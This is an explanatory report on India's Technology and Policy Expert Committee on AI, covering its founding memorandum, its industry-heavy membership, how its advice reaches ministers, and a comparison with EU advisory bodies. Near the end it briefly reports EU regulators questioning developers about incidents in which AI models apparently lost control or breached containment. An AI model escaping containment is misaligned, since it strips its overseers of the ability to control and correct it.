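# India's Technology and Policy Expert Committee on Artificial Intelligence

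## What the committee is and how it came about

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) is a six-member body that advises the Indian government on artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI policy, created it on 13 April 2026. The committee advises the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG, or "the Group"), a panel of two ministers and eight senior officials that MeitY set up on the same day to coordinate AI policy across the government.

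The founding document, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), contains little more than a list of members and a list of tasks, with no rules of procedure. The secretary of MeitY, its most senior civil servant, chairs the committee, and the other members are two professors and the representatives of three industry associations. The committee is to give the Group the expertise it needs and brief it on AI matters of national importance. It is also to provide input on new AI capabilities, identify risks and regulatory gaps (harms or activities that existing law does not cover, or covers unclearly), track AI policy abroad, and contribute to India's diplomacy on AI governance.

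The public heard about the committee five days later, on 18 April. Digital India (2026), a government site, lists the press release under that date, and the state broadcaster reported the news that evening in News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Some coverage, including Tech Observer (2026), says MeitY announced the committee on 13 April, which is the date on the memorandum. News of the Group came out on 16 April in a Press Trust of India report, which Rediff published as *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

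### What an office memorandum can and cannot do

MeitY created the committee by office memorandum, a written executive instruction that Indian ministries use to convey decisions. A deputy secretary signed it with the approval of the minister for electronics and information technology, and sent copies to the members and a few offices inside the ministry. The memorandum cites no statute and did not need to, because Article 73 of the Constitution extends the central government's executive power to the subjects on which Parliament may legislate. Ministries routinely set up advisory panels under this power.

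This makes a memorandum quick to issue but fairly weak. It can name members, give them tasks and tell officials to work with them, but it cannot create an offence, put a new legal duty on a company or override an Act of Parliament. This one does not let the committee demand documents from an AI developer or compel anyone to answer its questions. The ministry could also change the committee's tasks, replace its members or close it down with another memorandum. In the press release, MeitY called the committee a "standing" body, and the memorandum sets no end date, but no law protects the committee's existence. By contrast, the Data Protection Board is a statutory body under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), so abolishing it would take a change in the law.

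MeitY created the Group in the same way, with a memorandum that has the same date, file number and signatory. Any influence the Group has comes from its members, above all its chair, who runs a ministry. Its decisions bind companies only when a ministry or regulator acts on them using its powers under an existing law.

### Who decides, who advises and who enforces

The minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chairs the Group, and the minister of state in the same ministry is vice-chair. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) gives the other eight seats to:

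- the Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the government on science and technology
- the Chief Economic Adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the secretaries of the departments of telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat
- the secretary of MeitY, who acts as convener and so sits on both bodies

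The Group has nine official tasks, called terms of reference. Six concern governance in the usual sense: coordinating policy across ministries and regulators, issuing guidelines to hold firms accountable for complying with Indian law, overseeing national AI governance initiatives, promoting responsible innovation, studying risks and the need for legal amendments, and developing India's position on AI governance.

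The remaining three are economic. With industry and others, the Group is to draw up a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade, covering which jobs it will affect and where. It is to assess effects on the labour market in advance and plan for the transition. It is also to sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to the available data and skills, the state of the law and the capacity of the labour market to adjust. A tool that works well and raises no legal problem could therefore be placed in "defer" if the workers it displaces cannot find other work. It is unclear what would follow from that label, since MeitY attached no consequence to it in the memorandum and the Group has no power to stop a company from going ahead.

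According to News On AIR, the ministry said the Group sets strategic direction and coordinates policy, while the committee turns technical and policy questions into guidance the Group can use. Neither body enforces anything, and India has no single regulator for emerging technologies. Enforcement belongs to the ministries and to sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India for banking and the Securities and Exchange Board of India for securities markets. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which first proposed a Technology and Policy Expert Committee in November 2025, leave it to these regulators to issue rules for their sectors, supervise compliance and handle grievances.

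Suppose a lender's AI credit-scoring system turns down creditworthy applicants from one region. The committee could tell the Group that the rules on digital lending do not clearly cover the problem. The Group could then issue guidelines or press for an amendment, but only the Reserve Bank or a court could order a change to the system.

In addition to its coordinating role, MeitY is the "nodal" ministry under the Guidelines, responsible for promoting AI adoption and for regulatory guidance. It is also the parent ministry of the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), whose 2022 directions require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours.

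The AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, is meant to research AI risks, test systems and draft standards. The Guidelines ask it to give the committee and the Group risk assessments, updates on industry compliance and policy recommendations. The formal duties of the three bodies overlap, since each is charged with looking for emerging risks and regulatory gaps. In practice, the institute is supposed to produce evidence, which the committee interprets for ministers. However, MeitY did not mention the institute in the committee's memorandum, so this arrangement is only a recommendation.

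### From an advisory group to the Guidelines

The committee's history goes back to 2023, when the government formed a high-level advisory group on AI, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. According to IndiaAI, the mission's official portal, the group included representatives of the relevant ministries, and its task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A subcommittee on governance did the detailed work, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who now sits on the expert committee.

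Accounts of these first steps differ slightly. The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum, a business group, dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023 in its *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, gives the same date for the subcommittee and says MeitY formed it. In the Guidelines, MeitY gives only the year and says the advisory group set up the subcommittee.

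MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment in early January 2025. The draft proposed a two-part structure similar to the eventual one. The first part was an inter-ministerial coordination committee or governance group, which the Principal Scientific Adviser and MeitY would lead, according to the summary in Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*. A law-firm summary on Creative First adds that this group would have included experts from industry and academia alongside officials. The second part was a "Technical Secretariat" inside MeitY to support the group.

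That secretariat was partly a forerunner of TPEC, judging by the functions the two share. The subcommittee described it as a technical advisory body to the coordinating group, placed it in MeitY and wanted it to combine several kinds of expertise, and the plan for TPEC kept all three features. But the secretariat was also meant to have operational duties. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, it would have run a database of AI incidents and negotiated voluntary transparency commitments with industry, and its staff would have included officials on deputation from other departments. Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) also lists metrics and protocols for AI accountability among the secretariat's tasks.

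By November 2025 much of this practical work had moved elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute took over evaluation metrics, draft standards and support for voluntary measures, and the incident database became a separate national project. TPEC kept the advisory role, and is probably best understood as a version of the old secretariat that only gives advice and has no staff.

The lack of a statutory basis also dates from the draft. The subcommittee advised against making either body a statutory authority at that stage, saying this needed more analysis of gaps and unintended effects. The Centre for Internet & Society accepted these reasons but still wanted checks. It warned that bringing in industry experts risked regulatory capture, where regulated companies come to steer the regulator, and suggested a cap on industry's share of the secretariat.

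The consultation closed on 27 February 2025 with more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies, industry associations and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY formed a drafting committee to review them and write the final text. Ravindran chaired this committee too, and the two other subcommittee members whom MeitY names, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, also joined, so the people who had designed the first version played a large part in the second.

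MeitY published the resulting Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The drafting committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws could deal with many of the risks. This made coordination more important, since many ministries and regulators administer those laws. The drafting committee therefore proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group (AIGG) to make policy across the government and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. It listed both among the short-term priorities, and MeitY acted on them a little over five months later.

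The Guidelines were published in November 2025, but an official PIB backgrounder of 15 February 2026 wrongly described them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", the international summit that India hosted that month. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026), on a parliamentary committee's AI report, gives the November date, and the Guidelines themselves refer to the summit as a future event.

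### How the AI Governance Group became AIGEG

The original plan still seemed to be going ahead in January 2026, when the Principal Scientific Adviser's office released a white paper on "techno-legal" governance, which means building legal requirements into the design of AI systems. According to a report by the news agency ANI, carried by Public TV (2026), the white paper describes an AIGG chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser and a TPEC in MeitY with expertise in law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety and cybersecurity.

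In the same month, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Ministry of Finance's annual Economic Survey, called the AIGG and its technical committee a strong foundation. But the ministry also wanted an "AI Economic Council", separate from the governance body, to control the pace of AI adoption in a country with abundant labour and limited safety nets.

MeitY combined the two in April. Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* (2026), published on a government-run information portal, presents the Group as implementing both the Guidelines and the Survey. The wording of the Group's tasks supports this. The six governance tasks repeat the Guidelines' description of the AIGG almost word for word. The three economic tasks closely follow the Survey, whose categories were "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", based on the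 same four tests of readiness.

Some of the Survey's stronger demands were dropped in the merger and are not in the Group's terms of reference. The finance ministry had wanted every major deployment or policy proposal to show a credible path to net social and economic benefit. It had also wanted strict limits on surveillance misuse, worker monitoring and algorithmic discrimination.

The membership changed a good deal as well:

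| | AIGG as proposed, November 2025 | AIGEG as created, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for electronics and information technology |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecommunications | MeitY, science and technology, telecommunications, economic affairs |
| Regulators | Telecom, competition and data protection bodies, plus sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank | None |
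| Advisory bodies and advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
| National security | No separate seat | National Security Council Secretariat |

The drafting committee had called its list illustrative, so MeitY broke no commitment by departing from it. MeitY gave no reasons for the change in the memorandum. Unlike a scientific adviser, a minister can commit a ministry and take a dispute to cabinet colleagues. But the new chair also heads the ministry responsible for promoting AI adoption, and an adviser from outside it might have been freer to question its plans.

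The lost seats are harder to explain. The Group is supposed to coordinate policy across the sectoral regulators, yet none of them is a member. It also develops India's position on AI governance, but the Ministry of External Affairs, to which the Guidelines assign AI diplomacy, has no seat. The National Security Council Secretariat may cover some of what the home ministry would have contributed, but the home ministry is responsible for policing. The Group can presumably invite any of these bodies to a meeting, but invitations are at the chair's discretion.

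MeitY did not update TPEC's terms of reference to reflect these changes. In the committee's memorandum, it still tells TPEC to advise the "AI Governance Group", a body that never came into existence under that name. This is probably legally harmless, since the ministry's press release makes clear that AIGEG is meant. But it suggests that MeitY took the committee's tasks from the Guidelines without revising them for the new Group, and a comparison of the texts supports this, as all six tasks come from the November 2025 proposal. None of them mentions jobs, the labour market or the sorting of AI uses, so on the Group's three economic tasks the committee has only its general duty to provide expertise. The drafting committee also intended TPEC to help review the rules on AI-generated deepfakes and to work with law enforcement on how to use reports of AI incidents, but MeitY left out both of these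 more specific tasks.

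## Choosing the members

Only two of the committee's six members appear by name in the memorandum. MeitY identified the chair by office and gave three seats to industry associations without saying who would represent them. The members are:

- the secretary of MeitY, as chair
- Professor B. Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras
- Professor Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar
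- a representative of NASSCOM, the National Association of Software and Service Companies
- a representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI)
- a representative of the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT)

Industry therefore holds half of the seats, and three of the five below the chair. Universities hold two and the government one.

MeitY was free to choose the members as it saw fit. The Guidelines called for a small group of experts and suggested five fields of expertise, but set no quotas or selection procedure. In its press release, which appears in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026), the ministry called the members "carefully selected" but did not explain how it chose them. The minister who approved the list also chairs the Group, so he approved his own advisers. This is normal for an advisory panel, but it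 means that nobody outside the ministry had a formal say in the choice.

### The chair and the two professors

The current secretary is S. Krishnan, a career civil servant who wrote the foreword to the Guidelines. He still held the post on 31 October 2026, when he unveiled a handbook on sharing data for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). Because the secretary chairs the committee, it will get a new chair whenever Krishnan retires or the government moves him. His successor may or may not know much about AI, since senior Indian civil servants often move between unrelated ministries.

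Ravindran brings most of the committee's known expertise in AI. He heads the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI at IIT Madras and founded the university's Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), according to ThePrint's *IIT-M professor appointed to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). His research spans more than three decades and covers responsible AI and deep reinforcement learning, according to New India Abroad's *IIT Madras Prof B Ravindran appointed to UN AI panel* (2026). AI companies now rely heavily on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, to train their leading models, so he is well placed to explain to ministers where new capabilities come from.

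Besides chairing the two committees behind the Guidelines, Ravindran sat on the Reserve Bank's committee on AI in finance, according to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*. The drafting committee adapted that panel's seven principles as the foundation of the Guidelines. He has therefore worked on the principles, the draft and the final text, and now advises on carrying them out. He knows why each provision is there, but he is probably less likely than a newcomer to tell ministers if the basic approach turns out to be a mistake.

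Ravindran also has international roles. On 12 February 2026, two months before MeitY created the committee, the UN General Assembly appointed him to the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which will publish an annual assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The UN picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* lists no one else for India. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so Ravindran does not speak for the Indian government there. But much of the evidence he reviews for the UN should be useful to TPEC, which has to brief the Group on similar subjects. CeRAI also lists him as a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, a Dutch government initiative.

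All this makes the committee quite dependent on one person, who has a university school to run and several other panels to attend.

Moona is a computer scientist too, but his background is in computer systems, including smart cards, rather than machine learning. He previously headed the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a research organisation under MeitY, so he has experience building technology for the government. According to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026), both universities have significant AI research programmes, so he can presumably also draw on colleagues.

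### How separate the three associations are

NASSCOM represents India's software and services companies, and MAIT represents makers of electronics and IT hardware. DSCI's *About us* describes the council as a not-for-profit industry body and think tank, set up by NASSCOM, that works on data protection, cybersecurity and critical technologies.

DSCI and NASSCOM have stayed close. DSCI's first board consisted of industry chief executives, NASSCOM officials, a former senior civil servant and an academic, according to IAPP's *A Self-Regulatory Initiative in Data Security and Privacy Protection* (2007). A NASSCOM vice-president later ran DSCI in the interim before it appointed a new chief executive (DSCI, 2015).

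DSCI and NASSCOM still share people at the top. DSCI's website profile *Mr. Srikanth Velamakanni* lists him as "Nominee Director, nasscom". He became NASSCOM's chairperson on 23 April 2026, ten days after the date of the memorandum, according to LatestLY's *Srikanth Velamakanni appointed Nasscom Chairperson, Kishor Patil named Vice Chairperson* (2026). He also runs Fractal, a listed Indian AI company. Neelam Dhawan, DSCI's chairperson since 1 April, sits on Fractal's board, according to DSCI's *Data Security Council of India appoints Neelam Dhawan as the new Chairperson* (2026).

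There is nothing improper about this, and DSCI has its own board, chief executive and specialism. If the committee discussed how to protect AI systems from attack, DSCI's representative would probably add something that NASSCOM's could not. But software companies have a lot of money at stake in questions such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and it is hard to imagine DSCI opposing NASSCOM on these, since NASSCOM founded it and has a nominee on its board. On such questions, the three industry seats represent two independent viewpoints, software and hardware.

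NASSCOM's representative speaks for some large American companies as well as Indian ones. The eleven members that attended the first meeting of its working group on data centres included Amazon Web Services, Google and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, along with Indian companies such as Tata Communications, according to its *Public Policy Monthly Mailer* (2025). These members might well disagree about whether government departments should favour Indian AI models, for example, and the association would have to look for a position that most of them could accept.

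### The three unnamed representatives

MeitY did not name the associations' representatives in the memorandum or the press release, and no names appeared in the April news coverage, so they do not seem to be public. This matters because the quality of the committee's advice depends on who attends. NASSCOM could send an engineer who has built AI systems or a policy officer whose job is to lobby the government, and the two would give very different advice. The memorandum also leaves open whether an association must send the same person each time.

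By contrast, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* names the individual members of its AI standards committee and their organisations. NASSCOM has three people on the committee: a technology director, the head of its AI unit and its lead on responsible AI. So NASSCOM has staff with relevant knowledge whom it could send to TPEC, and the government has no general objection to publishing such names.

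### The expertise the Guidelines suggested

The drafting committee suggested that TPEC's members should have experience in five fields. The table compares these with the seats that MeitY filled.

| Field suggested in the Guidelines | Seats that could supply it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development in frontier technologies | Ravindran | Plainly covered |
| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran and Moona, possibly the associations | Plainly covered |
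| Law and public policy on emerging technologies | For policy, the secretary, Ravindran and the associations; for law, nobody named | Policy arguably covered, law not |
| Public administration, including current and former officials | The secretary, and Moona through C-DAC | Plainly covered |
| National security, including law enforcement | For cybersecurity, DSCI and Ravindran; for law enforcement, nobody named | Cybersecurity arguably covered, law enforcement not |

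The drafting committee introduced its list with "such as", so MeitY was free to depart from it. The expert committee is strong on technology and administration but weak on law and security, though that could change if an association sent a lawyer or a former police officer.

The lack of a lawyer is the more serious weakness, since one of the committee's tasks is to identify regulatory gaps. That requires reading the existing statutes and working out whether they cover a given harm. The drafting committee had a lawyer, Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal. The secretary can ask MeitY's cyber laws division for help, which would be enough for routine questions. But those officials report to him and may be reluctant to say that rules their division wrote are inadequate.

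DSCI has a reasonable claim to expertise in national security. It works with the armed forces and the police, and one of its stated aims is to improve cybercrime investigation. Ravindran chaired a government task force on cybersecurity for AI, in addition to his role on the military commission. However, the Guidelines' list of national security risks goes beyond cybersecurity to include disinformation campaigns, autonomous weapons and border security, and nobody on the committee is known to have worked in the armed forces, the police or intelligence. By contrast, two of the eight advisers on the board of BharatGen, a government-backed company that develops AI models, are former deputy chiefs in the military, according to *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* (Kanchwala, 2026). MeitY may have felt that the National Security Council Secretariat's seat on the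 Group was enough.

MAIT fits the list least well because the drafting committee did not include hardware manufacturing among the five fields. However, MAIT's members know about servers, devices and supply chains, which matter for India's plans to expand its computing capacity.

MeitY had recently chosen a broader mix of members for a committee on deepfakes, which a court had told the government to appoint. According to CeRAI, the committee consisted of Ravindran, three ministry officials, the director of the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a legal representative, and people from DSCI, C-DAC and a university. The court also told the committee to consult victims of deepfakes. TPEC has a far wider remit, but its named members include no lawyer or police official, and it has no duty to consult anybody.

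### Whether the panel covers "digital policy"

MeitY's press release described the members as experts "spanning academic research, the technology industry and digital policy". The two professors represent academic research and the three associations represent the technology industry, so the secretary is the only member who could represent only digital policy. He works on it as head of the ministry that makes it, but a reader of the press release would probably expect an expert from outside the government.

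The committee has no named member who studies technology policy full time and independently of both the government and industry. DSCI and Ravindran could still count as digital policy experts, which would make the description accurate. DSCI, which the software industry created, calls itself a think tank, and one of its objectives is to be a trusted adviser to the government on technology policy. Ravindran has spent much of the past few years writing policy, though his main profession is still computer science. Tech Observer went further than the ministry and wrote that the panel includes "digital policy specialists", which the list of members does not support.

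### The case for a small, industry-heavy committee

Six people can meet at short notice, and each has time to speak at length in an hour. The Bureau of Indian Standards' committee has seats for at least 29 organisations. A group that size is useful for agreeing on a technical standard but would be unwieldy for briefing a minister about a model released last week. The drafting committee asked for a small group for this reason.

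Industry also knows things that the government does not. The Guidelines acknowledge that regulators do not fully understand many of the technical and organisational relationships between the companies that develop AI and those that use it. The associations can ask their members how a system works or what a proposed rule would cost, and get answers within days without any legal power to demand them. An academic or a campaigner would often have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

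Three associations are also better than three companies, because a company would tend to argue for rules that suit its own products, whereas an association has to find a position that rivals can share. The associations also have only an advisory role.

### The case against

The companies with the best information also have a stake in the outcome. On copyright, the Guidelines say that the law may need amending to let developers train AI models on a large scale while protecting copyright holders. NASSCOM's members include companies that would benefit from a broad exception, but authors, publishers and musicians, who would bear much of the cost, have no seat. Liability raises the same problem, because stricter rules would cost the associations' members money and benefit people harmed by AI systems. The associations' advice may well be honest and accurate, but the Group will hear one side from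 standing members and will have to look for the other elsewhere.

The Centre for Internet & Society was worried about this when it suggested a cap on industry's share of the earlier secretariat. MeitY set no cap for TPEC. Industry cannot outvote the other members if all six vote, but the memorandum contains no voting rules. In a committee this small, who is present to raise an objection matters more than whether industry could win a vote.

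No named member is a lawyer, a social scientist or an economist, and nobody represents workers or civil society. The lack of a lawyer departs from what the drafting committee suggested, but its list did not mention social science, labour or civil society. Criticism of those other omissions therefore applies to the Guidelines as well as to MeitY.

Yet the Guidelines give reasons to want such people. They single out children, whom recommendation algorithms can harm by maximising engagement, and women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes. They also call for a risk framework that reflects India's social, economic and cultural conditions. A child psychologist or a sociologist who studies caste discrimination would know more about these subjects than a hardware manufacturer. In his foreword, Krishnan promised "consistent dialogue between the government, domain experts, industry, and civil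 society". The committee he now chairs has members from the first three groups but none from civil society.

A standing adviser can influence which proposals officials consider, whereas civil society groups that take part in a public consultation, such as the one on the draft report, respond to a proposal officials have already settled on. Consultations can also include few of these groups. On 7 April 2026, six days before the date of the memorandum, digital rights activists complained about a MeitY meeting on changes to the rules for online platforms. Few civil society groups were there, according to The Federal's *Activists slam MeitY's IT Rules consultation with 'spare' civil society participation*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, pointed out that industry had already had its own meeting and that company representatives attended this one too. The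 dispute did not concern TPEC, but it suggests that consultation is a poor substitute for a seat on the committee.

Adding a technology lawyer, a labour economist and someone from a consumer or digital rights group would address much of this criticism. The committee would still be small, with nine members, and industry's share would fall to a third.

### The complaint that industry and academia are shut out

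In an April opinion piece, ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), a retired senior civil servant made nearly the opposite complaint, that the Group is a gathering of officials with no permanent members from industry or academia. Outside experts might be invited occasionally, but "sporadic consultation is not the same as structural inclusion". The columnist wanted a "Supreme AI Council" under the prime minister, with permanent seats for the defence and education ministries, industry leaders, and researchers in AI, economics, law and ethics. The Group would carry out the council's decisions.

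The column does not mention TPEC, though the committee answers part of the complaint. Giving two professors and three associations standing seats on a body set up to advise the Group is more than sporadic consultation.

It falls well short of what the columnist wanted. The professors and the associations do not sit on the Group, so they have no right to be present when ministers discuss their advice. The columnist also asked that industry's members be "identified principals" rather than "rotating nominees", but the unnamed representatives on TPEC could easily be the latter. Of the four research fields in the column, only AI has a named expert on the committee.

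MeitY's arrangement for industry is easier to defend than the columnist's. Companies should be able to explain how their technology works and how a rule would affect them, but if they also sat on the body that issues guidelines, they would help decide their own obligations. The case for keeping academics off the Group is weaker, since most of them have no comparable financial interest, and an independent scientist there could question both officials and companies. The Principal Scientific Adviser has a seat on the Group and can do some of this, but he works for the government.

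Others have objected to the absence of sectoral regulators from the Group. In an April 2026 commentary, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, Nadkarni wrote that this had raised questions about how comprehensive the new structure is. TPEC does not fill the gap, because MeitY gave no seat on it to the Reserve Bank or any other regulator. To find out how banks are using AI, the committee will have to ask the Reserve Bank, or rely on what Ravindran learned on the Reserve Bank's panel and what NASSCOM's members are willing to share.

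## Getting advice to the people who decide

Suppose DSCI hears from its members that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) are copying customer records to places they do not belong, and that companies often cannot tell afterwards what an agent did. The worry is realistic, since in mid-October 2026 CERT-In issued a "critical" advisory about AI agents accessing sensitive data, according to Rediff's *Parliamentary Panel To Tackle Social Media, AI, Cybersecurity* (2026). Suppose also that DSCI's representative on the committee thinks companies should have to log everything their agents do.

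This idea would have to pass from the committee to the Group, and then to someone with legal powers, before it could become a rule. MeitY has put only parts of that route in writing. Readers have to infer the rest from the two memoranda and the Guidelines.

| Step | Written down | Implied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the matter | The committee identifies risks and regulatory gaps | It can start work without a request from the Group | Whether a single member, a regulator or a member of the public can put an item on the agenda |
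| Gathering evidence | The Guidelines ask the AI Safety Institute to help; the memorandum has nothing on this | Members rely on their own knowledge and contacts | Whether the committee can commission research |
| Forming a view | Nothing | The secretary, as chair, leads the discussion | Whether members vote or look for consensus |
| Reaching the Group | The committee briefs the Group | The secretary carries the advice | Whether advice is in writing, and whether other members can present it |
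| Deciding | The Group issues guidelines and studies the need for legal amendments | The minister, as chair, has the most say | Whether the Group has to consider the advice at all |
| Acting | Ministries and regulators enforce the law in their own fields | MeitY acts on matters within its remit | How much weight regulators give to the Group's guidelines |

The committee is supposed to identify risks, so DSCI's representative could probably raise the logging idea without waiting for ministers to ask. If the Group liked it, CERT-In could turn it into a binding direction under the Information Technology Act, as it did with incident reporting in 2022. The Reserve Bank could impose a similar rule on banks, but it would make its own decision.

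### One official on both sides

Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY, chairs the committee and is also the "Member Convener" of the Group, according to MeitY's memorandum on the Group. MeitY did not define the role, but in Indian government practice a convener usually calls the meetings, circulates the papers and keeps the record. Krishnan therefore leads the experts' discussions and probably decides when the Group receives their advice and in what form.

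Expert panels often have little influence because nobody with authority reads their reports. The chair of this one runs the minister's own ministry, knows which decisions are coming up, and can ask for the experts' view while it could still affect them. He can also tell his staff to turn a rough idea into a draft rule. For example, he could take the logging idea to the Group and, if ministers agreed, hand it within weeks to CERT-In, which is part of MeitY.

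The drawback is that the other five members have no formal route to the ministers. Even in good faith, the secretary could filter their advice. He would have to condense an hour of argument into a page or a few minutes of speech. He would naturally keep the points that seemed practical to him, and the ministers would not know what he had left out.

The problem is worst when the advice concerns MeitY itself. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the ministry's budget figures for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission has about 104 billion rupees over five years, of which about 205 million, or 0.2%, is for "Safe & Trusted AI", the part that includes the AI Safety Institute. If one of the professors thought this was far too little, he would have to tell the head of the ministry that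 runs the mission, who would then pass the criticism on to the minister responsible for the mission.

The original plan offered some protection, perhaps unintentionally. MeitY named no chair for the committee in the Guidelines, and the Principal Scientific Adviser was to chair the Group, so the advice would have gone to someone outside the ministry.

Some informal checks remain. The Principal Scientific Adviser still sits on the Group, and his office has worked with Ravindran since 2023, so the two can presumably talk without going through the secretary. The Chief Economic Adviser could also ask to hear from an expert directly. But either adviser would need some reason to suspect he was missing something. A more reliable solution would be to send the committee's written advice unedited to all ten members of the Group and let the professors attend when the Group discusses it.

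### What the memorandum leaves out

In its memorandum on the committee, MeitY set no length of service, meeting frequency or quorum, and provided no secretariat or budget. It did not give the committee power to invite outsiders. It also did not require members to declare their interests, and made no provision for recording dissent or publishing advice. The Group has no duty to reply to anything the committee sends it.

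Some of these gaps are fairly harmless. The chair can set the date of the next meeting without a rule, and can presumably invite a guest if nobody objects.

Ministry staff can also do the paperwork. MeitY sent a copy of the memorandum to an official it lists as "GC (KB)", probably Kavita Bhatia, a senior MeitY scientist who is chief operating officer of IndiaAI and was on the drafting committee for the Guidelines. That office may be handling the committee's business, but its officials also have a national mission to run and are unlikely to have much time to do research for the committee. Without its own staff or budget, the committee will mostly rely on what its members already know or can find out through their employers. This favours the industry associations, which have policy teams, over two professors who also have university duties.

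The lack of a quorum requirement is a bigger problem in a group of six than it would be in a much larger one. No rule stops the secretary from meeting the three associations without either professor and passing on the result as the committee's advice, though nothing suggests that he has done this.

Declarations of interest would also help ministers judge how much weight to give a piece of advice. Everyone knows whom NASSCOM represents, but the person it sends may own shares in an AI company or work for one of the association's members, and a professor's research centre may depend on grants from technology companies. Declaring such interests would not disqualify anybody.

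Ministers would also want to know about dissent. If five members thought a new AI model posed no particular danger and the sixth disagreed, the sixth might be the only one who had studied the question. Recording a minority view takes a paragraph. Replying to the committee's advice would take the Group somewhat more work, but the committee would then learn whether ministers found the advice wrong, too late or inconvenient, and could do better next time.

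There is a reasonable case for keeping the committee informal. A professor may be more willing to tell a minister that a flagship programme is failing if the remark will not be reported, and a company may share details of a security flaw only in confidence. This justifies keeping some discussions private, but it is a weak reason to withhold the dates of meetings or who attended. MeitY could supply most of the missing rules in a second memorandum of a page or two.

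### How the European Union separates experts from interested parties

The European Union splits the work India gives to one committee. Its 2024 AI Act provides for a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum of companies, civil society groups and others with a stake in the rules. Both advise the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

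| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum | TPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 60 experts | No fixed number; two EU agencies and three standards organisations have permanent seats | 6 |
| Appointment | The Commission selects people for their scientific or technical expertise; they serve in a personal capacity | The Commission selects stakeholders, balancing commercial and non-commercial interests | MeitY chose two professors and three associations, and its secretary is chair |
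| Rules on interests | Members must be independent of AI developers and publish declarations of interest | Members openly represent interests | None |
| Powers | Can formally alert the Commission to risks from a model, and ask it to demand information from a developer | Can give opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the member states' AI Board requests them | Can brief the Group and provide input |
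| Meetings in 2026 | Two regular meetings, the second on 23 November, and a special meeting on 9 October | 19 June and 16 November | None on public record |

The panel has already had some influence on enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and after the special meeting in October they contributed questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

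The forum has two co-chairs. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, of the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, represents commercial ones. Members elected them for two years at the November meeting and adopted rules of procedure the same day, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The leaders of the panel and the AI Board also attended to explain their work.

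The main benefit of this split is that recipients can tell what kind of advice they are getting. Suppose each body recommended against compulsory safety tests for new models. The panel's recommendation would be a scientific judgement by people with no stake in the answer. The forum's would be a position that interested parties had agreed on. TPEC's could be either, and a minister would have trouble telling whether the professors had been persuaded or had merely gone along with the associations.

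The AI Board, where member states coordinate their policies, is the closest EU equivalent to the Group. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) dates that meeting to 18 November. The Commission numbers the meetings, so anyone can see how many times the board has met.

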